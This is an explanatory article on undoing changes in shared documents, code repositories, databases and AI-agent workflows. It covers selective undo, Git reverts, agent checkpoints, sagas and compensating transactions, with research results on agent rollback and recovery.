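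Suppose an attacker adds an account for herself to a computer's password file. The administrator later adds an account for Alice to the same file, and Alice logs in. Restoring the old file would delete Alice's account along with the attacker's. Undoing every action that had read the altered file would also undo Alice's login and everything she did afterwards. The recovery program Retro restores the old file and re-runs the command that created Alice's account, so the file contains Alice's entry but not the attacker's.

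Retro then has to determine which later actions to repeat. It can treat each entry in the password file as a separate object, so Alice's login depends only on her own entry. That entry is the same as before, so Retro doesn't need to repeat the login or any of her later work. In general, Retro skips an action if the repair has not changed its inputs in a way that matters, so a small repair doesn't require rerunning the whole history.

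Kim and colleagues tested Retro on two real attacks, two designed to be difficult and six from earlier research. Retro could often repair the machine without help from users, but people still had to identify the attack. They also sometimes had to decide what to do when the repaired history no longer matched what someone had already seen or received. Depending on the workload, recording made programs take 35% to 127% longer and produced 4 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day. The lower figures came from a website for submitting conference papers, under the traffic it had received in the half hour before a deadline.

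### When instructions change while an agent is working

AI agents face the same problem when a user revises an instruction mid-task. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that identifies which of an agent's steps remain valid after such a revision. The system treats the task as a graph in which each step may use the results of earlier ones. For every step, it records which fields the step read as data and which determined whether the step should run.

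A step remains valid if it meets three conditions: no later revision has changed anything it read, the earlier steps it used are still current, and it still has authority for any effect it would have. Suppose an agent is planning a trip and the user lowers the budget. REVISE would assign one of five actions to each step:

- **Cancel** the hotel search, which is running and has read the old budget.
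- **Avoid** starting the itinerary, which needs the hotel.
- **Recompute** the choice of flight, which was finished but relied on the old budget. The cancelled and avoided steps also run with the new budget if the plan still needs them.
- **Continue** looking up museum opening hours, which don't depend on the budget.
- **Reuse** the completed weather forecast.

The last two decisions are provisional. A running step might read the budget after REVISE has allowed it to continue, so the system checks each step again before accepting its result. Until then, it holds back any effects on other tools.

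Qi and colleagues compared REVISE with restarting the whole task and with repeating everything from the earliest affected step onwards. In applications built with LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows, REVISE made 56.0% fewer model calls than a full restart and 43.6% fewer than repeating from the earliest affected step. With a second framework, LLMCompiler, the reductions were 40.6% and 31.3%. The amount of text the model processed with LLMCompiler fell by only 7.9% and 5.8%, so the calls REVISE avoided there must have been short.

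All 15,939 test runs gave the same result as a restart from the latest instructions, with no outdated output or effect. Of those runs, 15,000 came from a test of performance under heavy load, and 300 were designed to test difficult timings and missing information. Avoiding steps didn't always make a task finish sooner. When the researchers replayed work on real code repositories, total time barely changed, because the result was often waiting on other steps.

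The method depends on a record of what each step read. REVISE fell back on a full restart in each of 48 test cases without detailed records. Ordinary logs may not record enough detail. Qi and colleagues examined 30 events from real coding sessions in which a user's message arrived while an agent was working. They judged 20 to be revisions, and in six of those, part of the work looked independent of the change. They counted these six only as candidates for reuse because the logs didn't show whether that part had read anything the user revised.

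The same calculation applies to an undo, although an undo differs slightly from a revised instruction, and Qi and colleagues tested changes within a single workflow rather than two actors' separate work on a shared document. If an agent had written Bob's paragraph and the system had logged that the agent read the abstract, Ann's undo would invalidate the paragraph and leave the agent's other edits alone.

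### Can the later work really run again?

Re-executing a transaction that adds two numbers gives a definite answer when the numbers change. The result of re-executing Bob's edit, as with Dix's mouse click, depends on which description of the action the program uses, and Bob's keystrokes fit three descriptions. If his action was to type certain words, re-execution puts the same paragraph back. If it was to discuss the uses that the abstract claims, the new paragraph should cover text alone. If it was to answer a reviewer who had asked about drawings, he might have written the paragraph whatever the abstract said.

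Bob could read the old abstract and write the section again, but he wouldn't produce what he would have written at the time. He now knows about Ann's mistake, has seen the rest of the paper change, and remembers his first version. The new section may be better, but it is new work, and the program can't get it without asking him.

A language model is easier to run again, because a system can give it the old abstract and withhold everything that came later. But a model's output is usually partly random, so two runs with the same abstract may produce different paragraphs. A difference between the original paragraph and the re-run therefore doesn't show what Ann's change contributed. A re-run produces only one of the paragraphs the agent could have written from the old abstract, and some of those are more likely than others.

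A system can limit this problem by keeping the recorded output of any step whose inputs haven't changed, as Retro and REVISE do. Randomness then enters only at steps that have to run again, but it can spread from there. If a regenerated paragraph makes the same point in different words, every later step that read the original now has a changed input, and a system that compares inputs strictly would repeat those steps too. Retro's test of whether a change matters would help, but for prose, someone has to judge whether two paragraphs mean the same thing.

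REVISE avoids part of the difficulty by keeping old work if it is valid under the current instructions. A system can check this from its records, without knowing what the agent would have done if history had gone differently. When a step fails the test, its new result only has to be acceptable now, which a reviewer may have to decide.

The same standard works in Bob's case. A program can restore the abstract, show him both versions of it beside his paragraph, and prompt him to check whether the paragraph is still correct. He may keep most of it and delete only the sentence that says the tool works for drawings.

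## What happens when an agent's change is rolled back in a shared repository or document?

People who want to remove an agent's change usually have two tools. A selective revert, which is a form of selective undo, reverses that change and keeps the changes others have made since. A snapshot rollback restores a whole saved state and discards everything written since, whoever wrote it. Git, the version-control system most software teams use, provides selective revert through its `revert` command. Coding agents mostly provide snapshot rollback, and their makers usually call the saved states checkpoints.

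### Git revert as a three-way merge

Git stores a project as a series of commits. Each commit is a complete copy of the project's files at one moment, with a link to its parent, the commit before it. A commit's change is the difference between it and its parent. To undo that change, Git has to apply the reverse of that difference to files that other people may have edited since.

It does this with a three-way merge, which is also how it combines two people's work. The method compares two versions of the project with a common base and works out what differs in each. When Ann reverts an agent's commit, Git uses these three versions:

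- **Base:** the project just after the agent's commit.
- **Current side:** the project as it is now, including everyone's later work.
- **Old side:** the project just before the agent's commit.

Git uses an older version as one of the sides because going from the base to that version is the inverse of the agent's change. It combines this inverse with the later work as if two people had started from the base and worked separately. Sun's concurrent inverse uses the same idea, but it adjusts the inverse for each later operation in turn, while Git compares only the three versions.

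If only one side differs from the base in a passage, Git takes that side's text. If both sides differ from the base in the same way, Git takes the text they share. If both differ from the base and from each other, Git stops and writes both versions into the file for someone to choose between.

Suppose a text file gives the radius of a circle as 6. An agent changes it to 12, and Bob then changes it to 4. If Ann reverts the agent's change, the base has 12, the current side has 4 and the old side has 6. Git reports a conflict and shows Ann the 4 and the 6 to choose from.

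Edits that cancel out don't affect the merge. If Bob changes the radius to 4 and later back to 12, the current side matches the base again, so the revert gives 6. DistEdit needed stored pointers to handle such pairs of edits, but Git ignores the steps in between.

A successful revert adds a new commit to the end of the history and leaves the agent's commit in place, much as undo does in Emacs. Ann can therefore revert the revert if she wants the agent's change back.

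### A clean revert that breaks the program

A revert can go through without conflict and still break the program. Suppose billing.py defines a Python function, `invoice_total(amount, tax)`, and checkout.py calls it with `tax=0.2`. An agent renames the parameter `tax` to `tax_rate` in both files and commits the change. Bob then adds a sales report in a new file, report.py, which calls the function with `tax_rate=0.2`. Ann prefers the old name and reverts the agent's commit.

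| File | Base | Current side | Old side | After the revert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| billing.py | `tax_rate` | `tax_rate` | `tax` | `tax` |
| checkout.py | `tax_rate` | `tax_rate` | `tax` | `tax` |
| report.py | No file | `tax_rate` | No file | `tax_rate` |

No file differs from the base on both sides, so Git finds no conflict. But Bob's report now passes `tax_rate` to a function that only accepts `tax`, and Python stops with an error when it reaches that line. If nobody runs the report until the end of the month, the error may go unnoticed until then.

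Programmers call this a semantic conflict: the changes combine without a textual conflict, but the program no longer works as intended. A textual conflict occurs when both sides change the same or adjacent lines in different ways. Git detects only textual conflicts, and some of the conflicts it reports are false alarms. For example, if Bob had corrected a comment on the line below the renamed parameter, Git would have reported a conflict even though the comment didn't depend on the name. DistEdit's first rules for neighbouring characters also produced false alarms.

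A compiler that checks every call, or a test that runs the report, would catch the wrong name, but a change of meaning is harder to catch. Suppose the agent had kept the name `tax` but switched from percentages to fractions, so that a 20% tax was written as 0.2 instead of 20. If Bob's report passes 0.2 after the revert, the function treats it as 0.2%, and the total for a sale of 100 comes to 100.20 instead of 120. The program runs without an error, so only a check of the amount would reveal the mistake.

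Bob's call, like his paragraph on drawings, depends on something he read. But in code the dependence is visible, because his file names the function it uses. Before reverting, Ann can search for every call to `invoice_total` and check which ones also need to change.

### The trap in reverting a merge

Agents often work on a branch, a separate line of commits that the team later merges into the main line. The merge creates a commit with two parents, one from each line. To revert the merge, someone has to tell Git which parent to treat as the main line. Git then removes the branch's changes from the files, but the branch's commits remain in the history.

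Reverting a merge causes trouble if the team later wants to merge the branch again. Suppose an agent builds an export feature in two commits, F1 and F2. The team merges them, finds a bug and reverts the merge. The agent then fixes the bug on its branch in a third commit, F3, and the team merges the branch again.

Git uses F2, the latest commit that both lines share, as the base for this merge. Since F2, the revert has deleted the feature from the main line, and the branch has gained only the changes in F3. Git therefore keeps the deletion and adds F3, unless F3 edits lines that the revert deleted, in which case Git reports a conflict. If F3 only adds a new file, the merge succeeds, and the main line contains the fix without the feature.

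To get the whole feature after its merge was reverted, someone has to revert the revert before merging the branch again. A person or agent who doesn't know about the earlier revert has no reason to do this. This step is necessary because Git's merge uses the history to determine which commits a branch already includes, and doesn't check whether their changes are still in effect.

### Patches that depend on other patches

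Darcs and Pijul are version-control systems that treat a project as a collection of patches, or recorded changes, instead of a chain of complete versions. To remove an old patch, Darcs moves it past the later ones, much as DistEdit does. If a later patch can't change places with the old one, it depends on the old one, and the user has to remove both or keep both.

Pijul stores dependencies with each patch. It tracks which patch added each line of a file, so a patch that deletes a line or inserts text beside it depends on the patch that added the line. Deleted lines stay in the data as tombstones, as in a text CRDT.

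Neither system would automatically protect Bob's report. He wrote it in a new file and didn't touch any lines the agent changed, so his patch appears independent. Darcs lets a user declare extra dependencies when recording a patch, so Bob could specify that his report needs the rename, but he would have to think of it at the time.

Darcs can also record a rename as the replacement of one word by another throughout a file, which helps in some cases. Suppose the agent had recorded its change to billing.py this way, and Bob had added his call in the same file. When Ann removed the rename, Darcs would move the replacement past Bob's patch and change his `tax_rate` to `tax`. Bob's altered patch is the translated operation *b*′ in Dix's condition. Darcs can produce it because the agent's patch describes a rename rather than a set of altered lines. But the replacement covers only the files it was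 recorded for, so it wouldn't correct report.py, and it affects every matching word in those files, including words unrelated to this parameter.

### Undo on a wiki page

MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, undoes an edit with the same kind of three-way merge. If the merge works, MediaWiki shows the user the result to check and save. If later edits conflict with the undo, the undo fails and the user has to make the correction by hand. When a revert conflicts in Git, the user gets a partly merged file to finish.

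MediaWiki merges pages line by line, and a whole paragraph is usually one line in a page's source text. If an agent adds a false sentence to a paragraph and Bob then corrects a comma elsewhere in it, his correction blocks the undo. If Bob had instead repeated the false claim in the introduction, MediaWiki could remove the agent's sentence and leave Bob's.

A user can instead do a snapshot rollback of a single page by opening an old version and saving it as the newest one.

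### What agent checkpoints restore

AI agents also need to return to an earlier state when their own work goes wrong. At each step, a language model chooses what to do next based on its context, which contains its instructions and the results so far. An early mistake can damage files and leave misleading information in the context.

Several systems from 2026 let an agent return to an earlier point and try again. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), which saves a checkpoint before each action. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves files and running programs together and can also reverse the agent's changes to a remote database.

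| System | What it restores | What it doesn't restore |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | The agent's context and the files in its workspace folder | Network requests, calls to outside services and other effects beyond the folder |
| RIR | The task environment and the agent's context | A separate memory of what the agent has learned |
| Planarian | Files and running programs in the agent's sandbox (an isolated area of the computer), and supported changes to a remote database | The agent's context, to which it adds a description of the restored state |

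Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks. With GPT-5.4, an agent that could rewind succeeded on 87.8% of them, compared with 62.2% for one that always carried on from its current state. They also continued each of 50 stuck runs both ways. Rewinding rescued 30% of them, and carrying on rescued 8%.

In one task, an agent using the smaller model GPT-5.4 mini had to repair software for astronomical images and build a catalogue without altering six deliberately damaged test files. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote those files. When it carried on, it made new damaged files that didn't match the originals. When it restarted from the beginning, it recovered the originals but lost its repairs and failed to finish in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs and completed the task.

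Restoring the agent's context without the files led to a success rate of 43.9%, which was worse than never rewinding. The restored context did not match the workspace, which still contained the abandoned changes. A rollback in a shared workspace could cause a similar mismatch for other agents, whose contexts would still describe files that the rollback had removed or replaced.

RIR tries to choose the latest checkpoint from before the problem arose, so that the agent loses as little valid progress as possible. It keeps general lessons, such as how a tool works, but treats facts that depended on the discarded actions as history that needs rechecking. Averaged across three benchmarks, its success rate was 3.04 to 6.57 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method, depending on the model. In one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, a method that records lessons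 without restoring anything did slightly better.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, an agent that could roll back scored 15 times as high in a Mario game as one without saved states, and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Some of the gain may have come from changes in the games' timing, because taking snapshots without allowing rollback also improved the scores. In tests on system administration and databases, saving and restoring states made tasks take 1% to 3% longer.

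In all three studies, each agent worked in an environment that nobody else was editing. The results therefore support rollback as a way for an agent to finish its own task, but they don't measure how it would affect a colleague's work. For example, RIR accounts for the progress a rollback would lose, but only the agent's own progress.

Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that no other user of the remote service changes the data the agent can read or write. Before the agent changes a database row, Planarian saves the old values, and a rollback puts them back. Suppose the agent raises a product's price from 40 to 50, and Bob then updates the stock count in the same row. If Planarian restores the whole row, the price returns to 40 but Bob's new count is lost. Rows the agent never changed would stay as they are, so restoring the row is still more selective than restoring the entire database.

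### What coding agents leave out

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, saves a checkpoint before each user prompt. As of September 2026, its documentation lists several kinds of change that checkpoints normally miss:

- files that the agent changes by running shell commands, instead of using its file-editing tools
- most edits by subagents, the helper agents that carry out parts of a task
- files that are links to other files
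- manual edits and edits from other sessions, unless they affect files that the current session has also changed

Because rewinding doesn't undo changes made by shell commands, it can cause the same failure as reverting the renamed parameter, even with nobody else involved. Suppose the agent renames `tax` in billing.py with its editing tool and then runs a shell command to update everything else. Rewinding restores billing.py but leaves the new name in the other files, so the program breaks.

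If an agent edits billing.py and Bob then edits it by hand, restoring the saved copy of the file to undo the agent's change can remove Bob's work too. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history and collaboration.

Anthropic's developer documentation describes a session in which one prompt reorganises a file and the next adds tests. The user can rewind to the second prompt's checkpoint, which keeps the reorganisation and removes the tests. But the user can't rewind to remove the reorganisation and keep the tests, because rewinding follows the order of linear undo.

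Other products save different things. According to Cursor's documentation in July 2025, its checkpoints tracked only the agent's changes, not manual edits. Docker's *Snapshots* describes an agent tool that saves the whole working folder in a hidden Git repository, separate from the project's own. The user can undo the agent's latest change or reset the whole folder to an earlier checkpoint. Both kinds of checkpoint are easy to confuse with version control, but their coverage is different, so a user has to know what a checkpoint includes before relying on it.

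### Restoring a snapshot is a global undo

Suppose Ann, Bob, Cara and an agent work in the same project folder. The table shows what happens to each change if Ann undoes the agent's rename at 10:40.

| Time | Event | Git revert | Restore only the files the agent edited | Restore the 10:00 snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The system saves a snapshot | | | |
| 10:05 | The agent renames `tax` in billing.py and checkout.py | Removed | Removed | Removed |
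| 10:20 | Bob adds report.py | Stays | Stays | Removed |
| 10:30 | Cara corrects a comment elsewhere in billing.py | Stays | Removed | Removed |

If the history list is A1 B1 C1, with one operation each from the agent, Bob and Cara, restoring the 10:00 snapshot has the same effect as three global undos, which would remove C1, then B1, then A1. But Ann restores the snapshot in one step and may never see Bob's and Cara's changes disappear.

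Restoring only the agent's files works like local undo for files that nobody else has edited. In billing.py, which someone else has also edited, it works like global undo and can remove that person's changes too. Only the Git revert removes the agent's operation and nothing else.

The snapshot's one advantage is that if the program worked at 10:00, it works again after the rollback, because the rollback removes Bob's report along with the rename. The other two methods keep his report but break it, leaving a combination of files that nobody has tested. If nobody else has changed anything since 10:00, all three methods give the same files.

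According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* (as of August 2026), the online app-building platform saves snapshots of a whole project, including its files, settings and conversation with the agent. Rolling back to one of these checkpoints removes all changes made after it. Replit advises users to tell their collaborators about rollbacks, and allows team administrators to roll back across different users' sessions.

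If Ann rolls back too far, she can roll forward to a later checkpoint. This can recover Bob's and Cara's work if the checkpoint includes it, but it also brings back the rename. Each checkpoint also creates a Git commit, so she may be able to revert the rename with Git instead.

By default, a rollback on Replit leaves the database unchanged. If the agent had renamed a database column as well as the function's parameter, the restored code would look for the column under its old name and not find it. Ann can choose to restore the development database too, but that also reverses other people's changes to it since the checkpoint. Restoring the live app's database requires a separate procedure.

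Git can also restore a snapshot with its `reset` command, which moves a branch back to an earlier commit. On a shared branch, this causes a further problem. Bob's computer still has the removed commits, so if he merges his copy with the shared one and uploads the result, the rename comes back. A revert avoids this by adding a commit that undoes the rename, and Bob receives that commit when he merges.

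### When people reuse an agent's unfinished work

In the timeline, the agent finishes its change before anyone builds on it. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied what happens when people can work on an agent's output while the agent is still producing it. Their agent, Cleo, creates designs in Figma, where the user can watch each step and edit the same canvas.

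An earlier version of the agent Cleo couldn't tell its own changes from the user's. In a study with ten designers, it sometimes misinterpreted or reversed their edits, and those who experienced this avoided stepping in while it worked. Cleo now keeps separate summaries of the user's changes and its own, and updates its plan when the user's edits conflict with it or suggest a new direction.

Twelve professional designers then used Cleo to complete part of a web portfolio and design a web page from scratch. The researchers analysed 255 turns, each made up of one request and Cleo's work in response. In 33.73% of the turns, designers edited, copied or otherwise worked directly on the design while Cleo was still running. They stopped Cleo early in only 7.06% of turns.

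Son and colleagues didn't study undo, but the five kinds of direct work that they identified have different consequences for anyone who later wants to remove Cleo's output:

| What the designer did | What would happen if someone removed Cleo's output |
|---|---|
| Copied part of the output for use elsewhere | The copy would stay |
| Duplicated the unfinished design and developed it separately | The duplicate would stay |
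| Edited an element while Cleo was working on it | The designer's edits to that element would disappear with it |
| Completed a task that Cleo had not yet started | The designer's part would stay, but might no longer match the rest |
| Changed one element to show Cleo what to do | Cleo's changes based on the example would disappear, but the example could stay |

Copies are a particular problem if the reason for removing the output also applies to them. Suppose Cleo uses a photograph that the company has no right to publish, and a designer copies it into another page. Undoing Cleo's insertion removes the original but leaves the copy, because the designer made it in a separate operation. The undo is correct by the counterfactual definition if the copy contains its own image data, but the company still has an unlicensed photograph on its website. To find it, the system would need a record of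 where each copied element came from.

Rolling back even a single request can discard a person's work and leave some of the agent's in place. Restoring a snapshot from before the turn would remove copies on the same canvas, but also everything else the designer had done there while Cleo was working. It would not remove a copy in another file.

The 33.73% figure comes from twelve people using a prototype built to encourage this kind of collaboration, so it may not apply to other tools. It also combines all five kinds of direct work, so it doesn't measure how often designers copied Cleo's output. But it shows that people can start to depend on an agent's work before the agent has finished. A team that waits until the end of a task to decide whether to keep the agent's work may already have other work to separate from it.

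## What can be undone once people or outside systems have acted on the change?

A program can restore only the data it stores. If people have signed a contract or made a payment because of a change, restoring the old record does not cancel the contract or return the payment.

In an invented example, a company's sales system gives a 10% discount on large orders. An AI agent that can edit the pricing rules misreads a request and raises the discount to 20%. Over the next week, staff send 40 quotes at the new rate, each for goods with a list price of $10,000, and 12 customers sign. A manager then notices the mistake and restores the 10% discount.

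Nobody else has edited the rule's field, so every method of selective undo restores it to 10%, and later quotes have the right price. But the 40 quotes already sent don't change, because each contains its own copy of the price.

| Result of the agent's change | Does restoring the rule reverse it? | What could offset it | Whose agreement that needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule gives 20% | Yes | Nothing further | Whoever controls pricing |
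| 28 unsigned quotes | No | Withdraw them and send corrected ones | Perhaps nobody outside the company, depending on the quotes' terms and local law |
| 12 signed contracts | No | Negotiate a new price, or honour the old one and accept the cost | Each customer, for a new price |
| Commission paid to staff on the 12 sales | No | Adjust later payments | The staff, unless their contracts allow it |
| Customers turned down rival offers | No | Release them from the contract, or pay them | The customer, and the rival if its offer is to be revived |
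| Customers know that the company offered 20% | No | Nothing | Not applicable |

Sending a corrected quote is a compensation, a new action meant to offset an earlier one whose effects cannot be erased. The customer still has the first quote and may ask why the price went up.

Even the financial loss is uncertain. At a 10% discount, each of the 12 customers would have paid $9,000 instead of $8,000, which suggests a loss of $12,000. But some may have signed only because of the larger discount, and the sales records can't show how many. If only seven would have signed at 10%, the company would have taken in $63,000 instead of $96,000, and whether the mistake lost it money would depend on what the goods cost to supply.

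The database researcher Gray (1981) compared a committed transaction to a contract. He wrote that the parties can annul a contract only if it was illegal, and that they otherwise adjust a bad one through further transactions, including legal action. Some legal systems also release a seller from an obvious pricing mistake, but the seller cannot settle the matter by editing its own database.

### Sagas

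In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) used compensation to keep transactions that last for hours or days from holding up many short ones. A database usually locks the data a transaction uses until the transaction finishes. They proposed dividing the long transaction into steps that commit separately, and called the whole sequence a saga.

Each step except the last has a compensating step. If a saga has steps T1 to T*n*, the database guarantees that one of two things happens. Either every step runs:

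T1 T2 … T*n*

Or the saga stops after some step T*j*, and the compensating steps run in reverse order:

T1 T2 … T*j* C*j* … C2 C1

For example, a customer wants to reserve seats on five flights, and the system fails after the third reservation. It then cancels the three reservations in reverse order. The fifth reservation needs no compensating transaction because the saga is complete once that reservation commits.

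Other customers can book while the saga is running, so a compensating step subtracts one from the flight's current number of reservations. Restoring the old number would omit those bookings.

A saga's recovery resembles local undo and has a similar weakness. Garcia-Molina and Salem note that the system makes no effort to notify or abort other transactions that may have seen a step's results before compensation. If a saga took the last seat on a flight and later gave it back, the system would not notify a customer turned away in between.

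### When compensation matches the counterfactual

A saga uses compensation when a task fails partway through, but in the discount example the change succeeded and the company discovered the mistake later. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) also cover this case in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*. They aimed to undo a transaction whose results others had already used, while keeping the others' work, which database repair by dependency removes.

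Korth and colleagues call compensation sound if the database ends in a state that the dependent transactions could have produced alone, from the same starting state. This resembles Prakash and Knister's counterfactual definition but is stricter. Prakash and Knister keep the later operations and adjust them, while Korth and colleagues consider what the later programs would have done if they had run without the original transaction. A program that read a different number might have taken a different branch.

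Compensation is provably sound if every operation in the dependent transactions commutes with every operation in the compensating one. As with local undo, the compensating transaction can then be moved back past the dependent ones until it is next to the original and the two cancel out.

The condition usually fails when a transaction reads the changed value and bases a decision on it. In this model, copying a value into a program's own memory counts as an operation. Copying a number and then subtracting 5 from the original leaves a different copy from subtracting first. Korth and colleagues illustrate the problem with a flight that has 100 seats:

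| Event | Seats reserved | Requests rejected so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 10 |
| One customer reserves 5 seats | 100 | 10 |
| Another asks for 3 seats and is refused | 100 | 11 |
| The first customer cancels | 95 | 11 |
| **If the first customer had never booked** | **98** | **10** |

The cancellation releases exactly the five seats the first customer reserved, but the second customer still has none. Korth and colleagues acknowledge that this compensation is not sound, yet they consider the result "intuitively acceptable". It may be acceptable to the airline, which has a consistent record and can sell the seats again, but the customer who was refused may have missed a trip.

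On an emptier flight, both requests would have succeeded, and cancelling the first would have left exactly the second customer's three seats booked. Whether the same compensating step is sound can therefore depend on how many seats are free.

The discount rule fails the condition in the same way. A quote shows 20% if staff copy the rate into it before the manager restores the rule, and 10% if they copy it afterward. Undoing the change is harder still once customers have decided whether to sign, because nobody can rerun those decisions with the other price.

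Korth and colleagues also define weaker standards, which only require the final state to keep certain desirable properties, such as never having more reservations than seats. Many business corrections aim for a similar standard. When a customer returns goods, the shop may already have ordered replacements and added the customer to a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether the customer gets cash or store credit and whether the shop cancels its order, and neither can be worked out from the original sale. Compensation can also do more than reverse an action, as when an airline cancels a reservation and gives the seat to someone on the waiting list.

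Korth and colleagues exclude what Gray called "real" actions, such as dispensing money or firing a missile, from their theory of compensation because no later operation can return the world to its earlier state. Even for other actions, Colombo and Pace found many competing formal accounts of compensation and no accepted standard theory in their 2013 survey, *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*.

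### Undo after people have read their mail

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an e-mail store that treats users' past experience as part of the problem. It lets the person who runs a mail server reverse a mistake, such as a badly configured spam filter, without losing the mail that arrived afterwards. Recovery has three stages:

- **Rewind:** the system restores all its stored data, including the operating system's, to a point before the mistake.
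- **Repair:** the operator corrects the filter or makes any other change.
- **Replay:** the system repeats the deliveries and user actions that it has recorded since that point.

The first stage is a snapshot rollback, and replaying logged requests then recovers most of what the rollback discarded. Replay works because a separate program between the users and the mail server records each request before the server handles it. For instance, the log contains Ann's request to delete a particular message, but not the changes the faulty server made to its files in response, so the repaired server can carry out the same request correctly.

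Replay can change messages that people have already read. Suppose a faulty filter lets an infected message into Ann's inbox, and she reads it. During replay, the repaired filter removes it. The system keeps a short fingerprint of what it showed her, so it can detect that something she saw is now missing. It then sends her a message apologising for the change and explaining it. If replay instead adds a message that the faulty filter had blocked, the system leaves it in her inbox without explanation, since the purpose of the repair is to recover lost mail.

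A user's later actions may also depend on what she read. If Ann deleted a message because of its contents, and the repair changes those contents, she might now want to keep it. The system cancels the deletion, tells her and lets her decide again. In general it cancels only dependent actions that destroy or overwrite data, so that users have less to redo.

The system also avoids changing an outcome that someone may have already acted on. If the server wrongly rejects a message, the sender immediately gets a notice that delivery has failed but the server will keep trying, typically for four hours. During that time, the operator can fix the fault and deliver the message. Once the server sends the final rejection, replay will not deliver the message, because the sender may have made other arrangements.

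In tests that simulated 10,000 users at peak load, the system added about half a second to a typical mail-reading session. A 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of the log. Rewinding took just under ten minutes, and replay ran 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so recovering from a day-old mistake could take many hours if traffic stayed near that peak. During recovery, the system delays new deliveries and lets users read their mail but not change it.

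Brown and Patterson believed that users would accept changes to their mail if the system explained them well enough. They based this on people's acceptance of filters that replaced suspicious messages with notices, and did not test it with users of their own system. Their method also repairs only the mail store, and they did not try to unsend mail that had gone out over the internet. If Ann had paid a false invoice before replay removed it, the explanatory message might prompt her to call her bank, but the store would have no record of the payment.

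### How agents find compensating steps

An ordinary saga has known steps, so a programmer can write a compensation for each one in advance, but an AI agent often chooses its next step while it works. Researchers have tried two ways of adding compensation to such agents.

SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) plans compensations before a task runs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model writes a plan for the task, a person approves it, and the model turns it into a program that pairs every operation with a compensating one. If a step fails, the program runs the compensations in reverse order. The model may misidentify the compensating operation or the information that operation needs.

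Perera and colleagues built RAC as an alternative that works with an agent's existing code. RAC records each call the agent makes to a tool (an external function such as "book flight"). If a call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault looks temporary, then uses a language model to look for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, RAC uses the log to compensate for every completed call, latest first.

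RAC looks for a call's compensation first in settings from the agent's developer, then in notes that the tool's developer has attached to the tool, and finally by querying a language model. The compensating tool may need data from the original call. For instance, "cancel flight" needs the confirmation number that "book flight" returned. RAC can take such data from its log, though it may again need a language model to match one tool's output to the other's input.

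The hardest new tests introduced failures that the agent's instructions did not mention. In two scheduling tasks, machines broke down temporarily or permanently. In the third, the agent had to book separate flights for three people. The last booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three. The plain agent used LangGraph, and a second version also had written instructions on how to recover.

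| Task | Language model | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdowns | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Temporary breakdowns | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Failed group booking | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Failed group booking | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

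RAC did best overall, but no method completed the group booking with the stronger model, and that task most clearly requires undoing earlier successes. Perera and colleagues suggest that the model's hallucinations caused the failures. Three runs per task are too few to show how often such failures would happen.

On an existing set of customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, where success meant either completing the task or properly handing the problem to a person. RAC was faster on airline and retail tasks. On telecom tasks, RAC took 58 seconds on average and processed 176,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), compared with 32 seconds and 100,000 tokens for SagaLLM. But RAC fully completed 99% of the telecom tasks, while SagaLLM completed 2% and handed most of the rest to a person.

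Planning ahead took much more work when something unexpected happened. In one extra test of permanent breakdowns, with no limit on time or text, SagaLLM made ten successive plans and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. These figures come from Perera and colleagues, who developed a competing system. They could not run SagaLLM's published code as it was, so they tested a version they had modified.

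If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is sensible for a tool that only looks something up or prints text, but it's a problem when other people have acted on what the tool did. Suppose the agent in the discount example had e-mailed the 40 quotes itself, and RAC found no tool for correcting or withdrawing them. RAC would restore the discount rule and treat the e-mails as harmless. Perera and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a future version might ask the user or a language model whether a tool has side effects.

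RAC compensates for everything in the agent's log, so it can't undo one bad action and keep the agent's later good ones. The tests measured whether agents finished their tasks or cleaned up after themselves, but not how cancelling a booking would affect a person who had relied on it.

Researchers have given little attention to recovery of any kind in agents that keep information between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on such agents and found that researchers concentrated more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it. It calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the life of stored information. It also argues that a commitment made to the outside world should remain traceable to the internal record that authorised it. In the discount example, each quote would be stored with the version of the rule that set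 its price. Without this link, the manager may not be able to tell the 40 mistaken quotes from others in which a salesperson deliberately agreed to 20%.

### When the agent doesn't know what happened

Both SagaLLM and RAC require information about which actions succeeded, and an outside service may not provide it. Suppose the company decides to send a $500 credit to a customer who signed at the wrong price and has since agreed to a new one. The agent asks the payment service to issue the credit, but the request times out. The service may have rejected the request, issued the credit but lost the reply, or still be processing it. If the agent tries again, the customer may receive $1,000, but if it stops, the customer may receive nothing.

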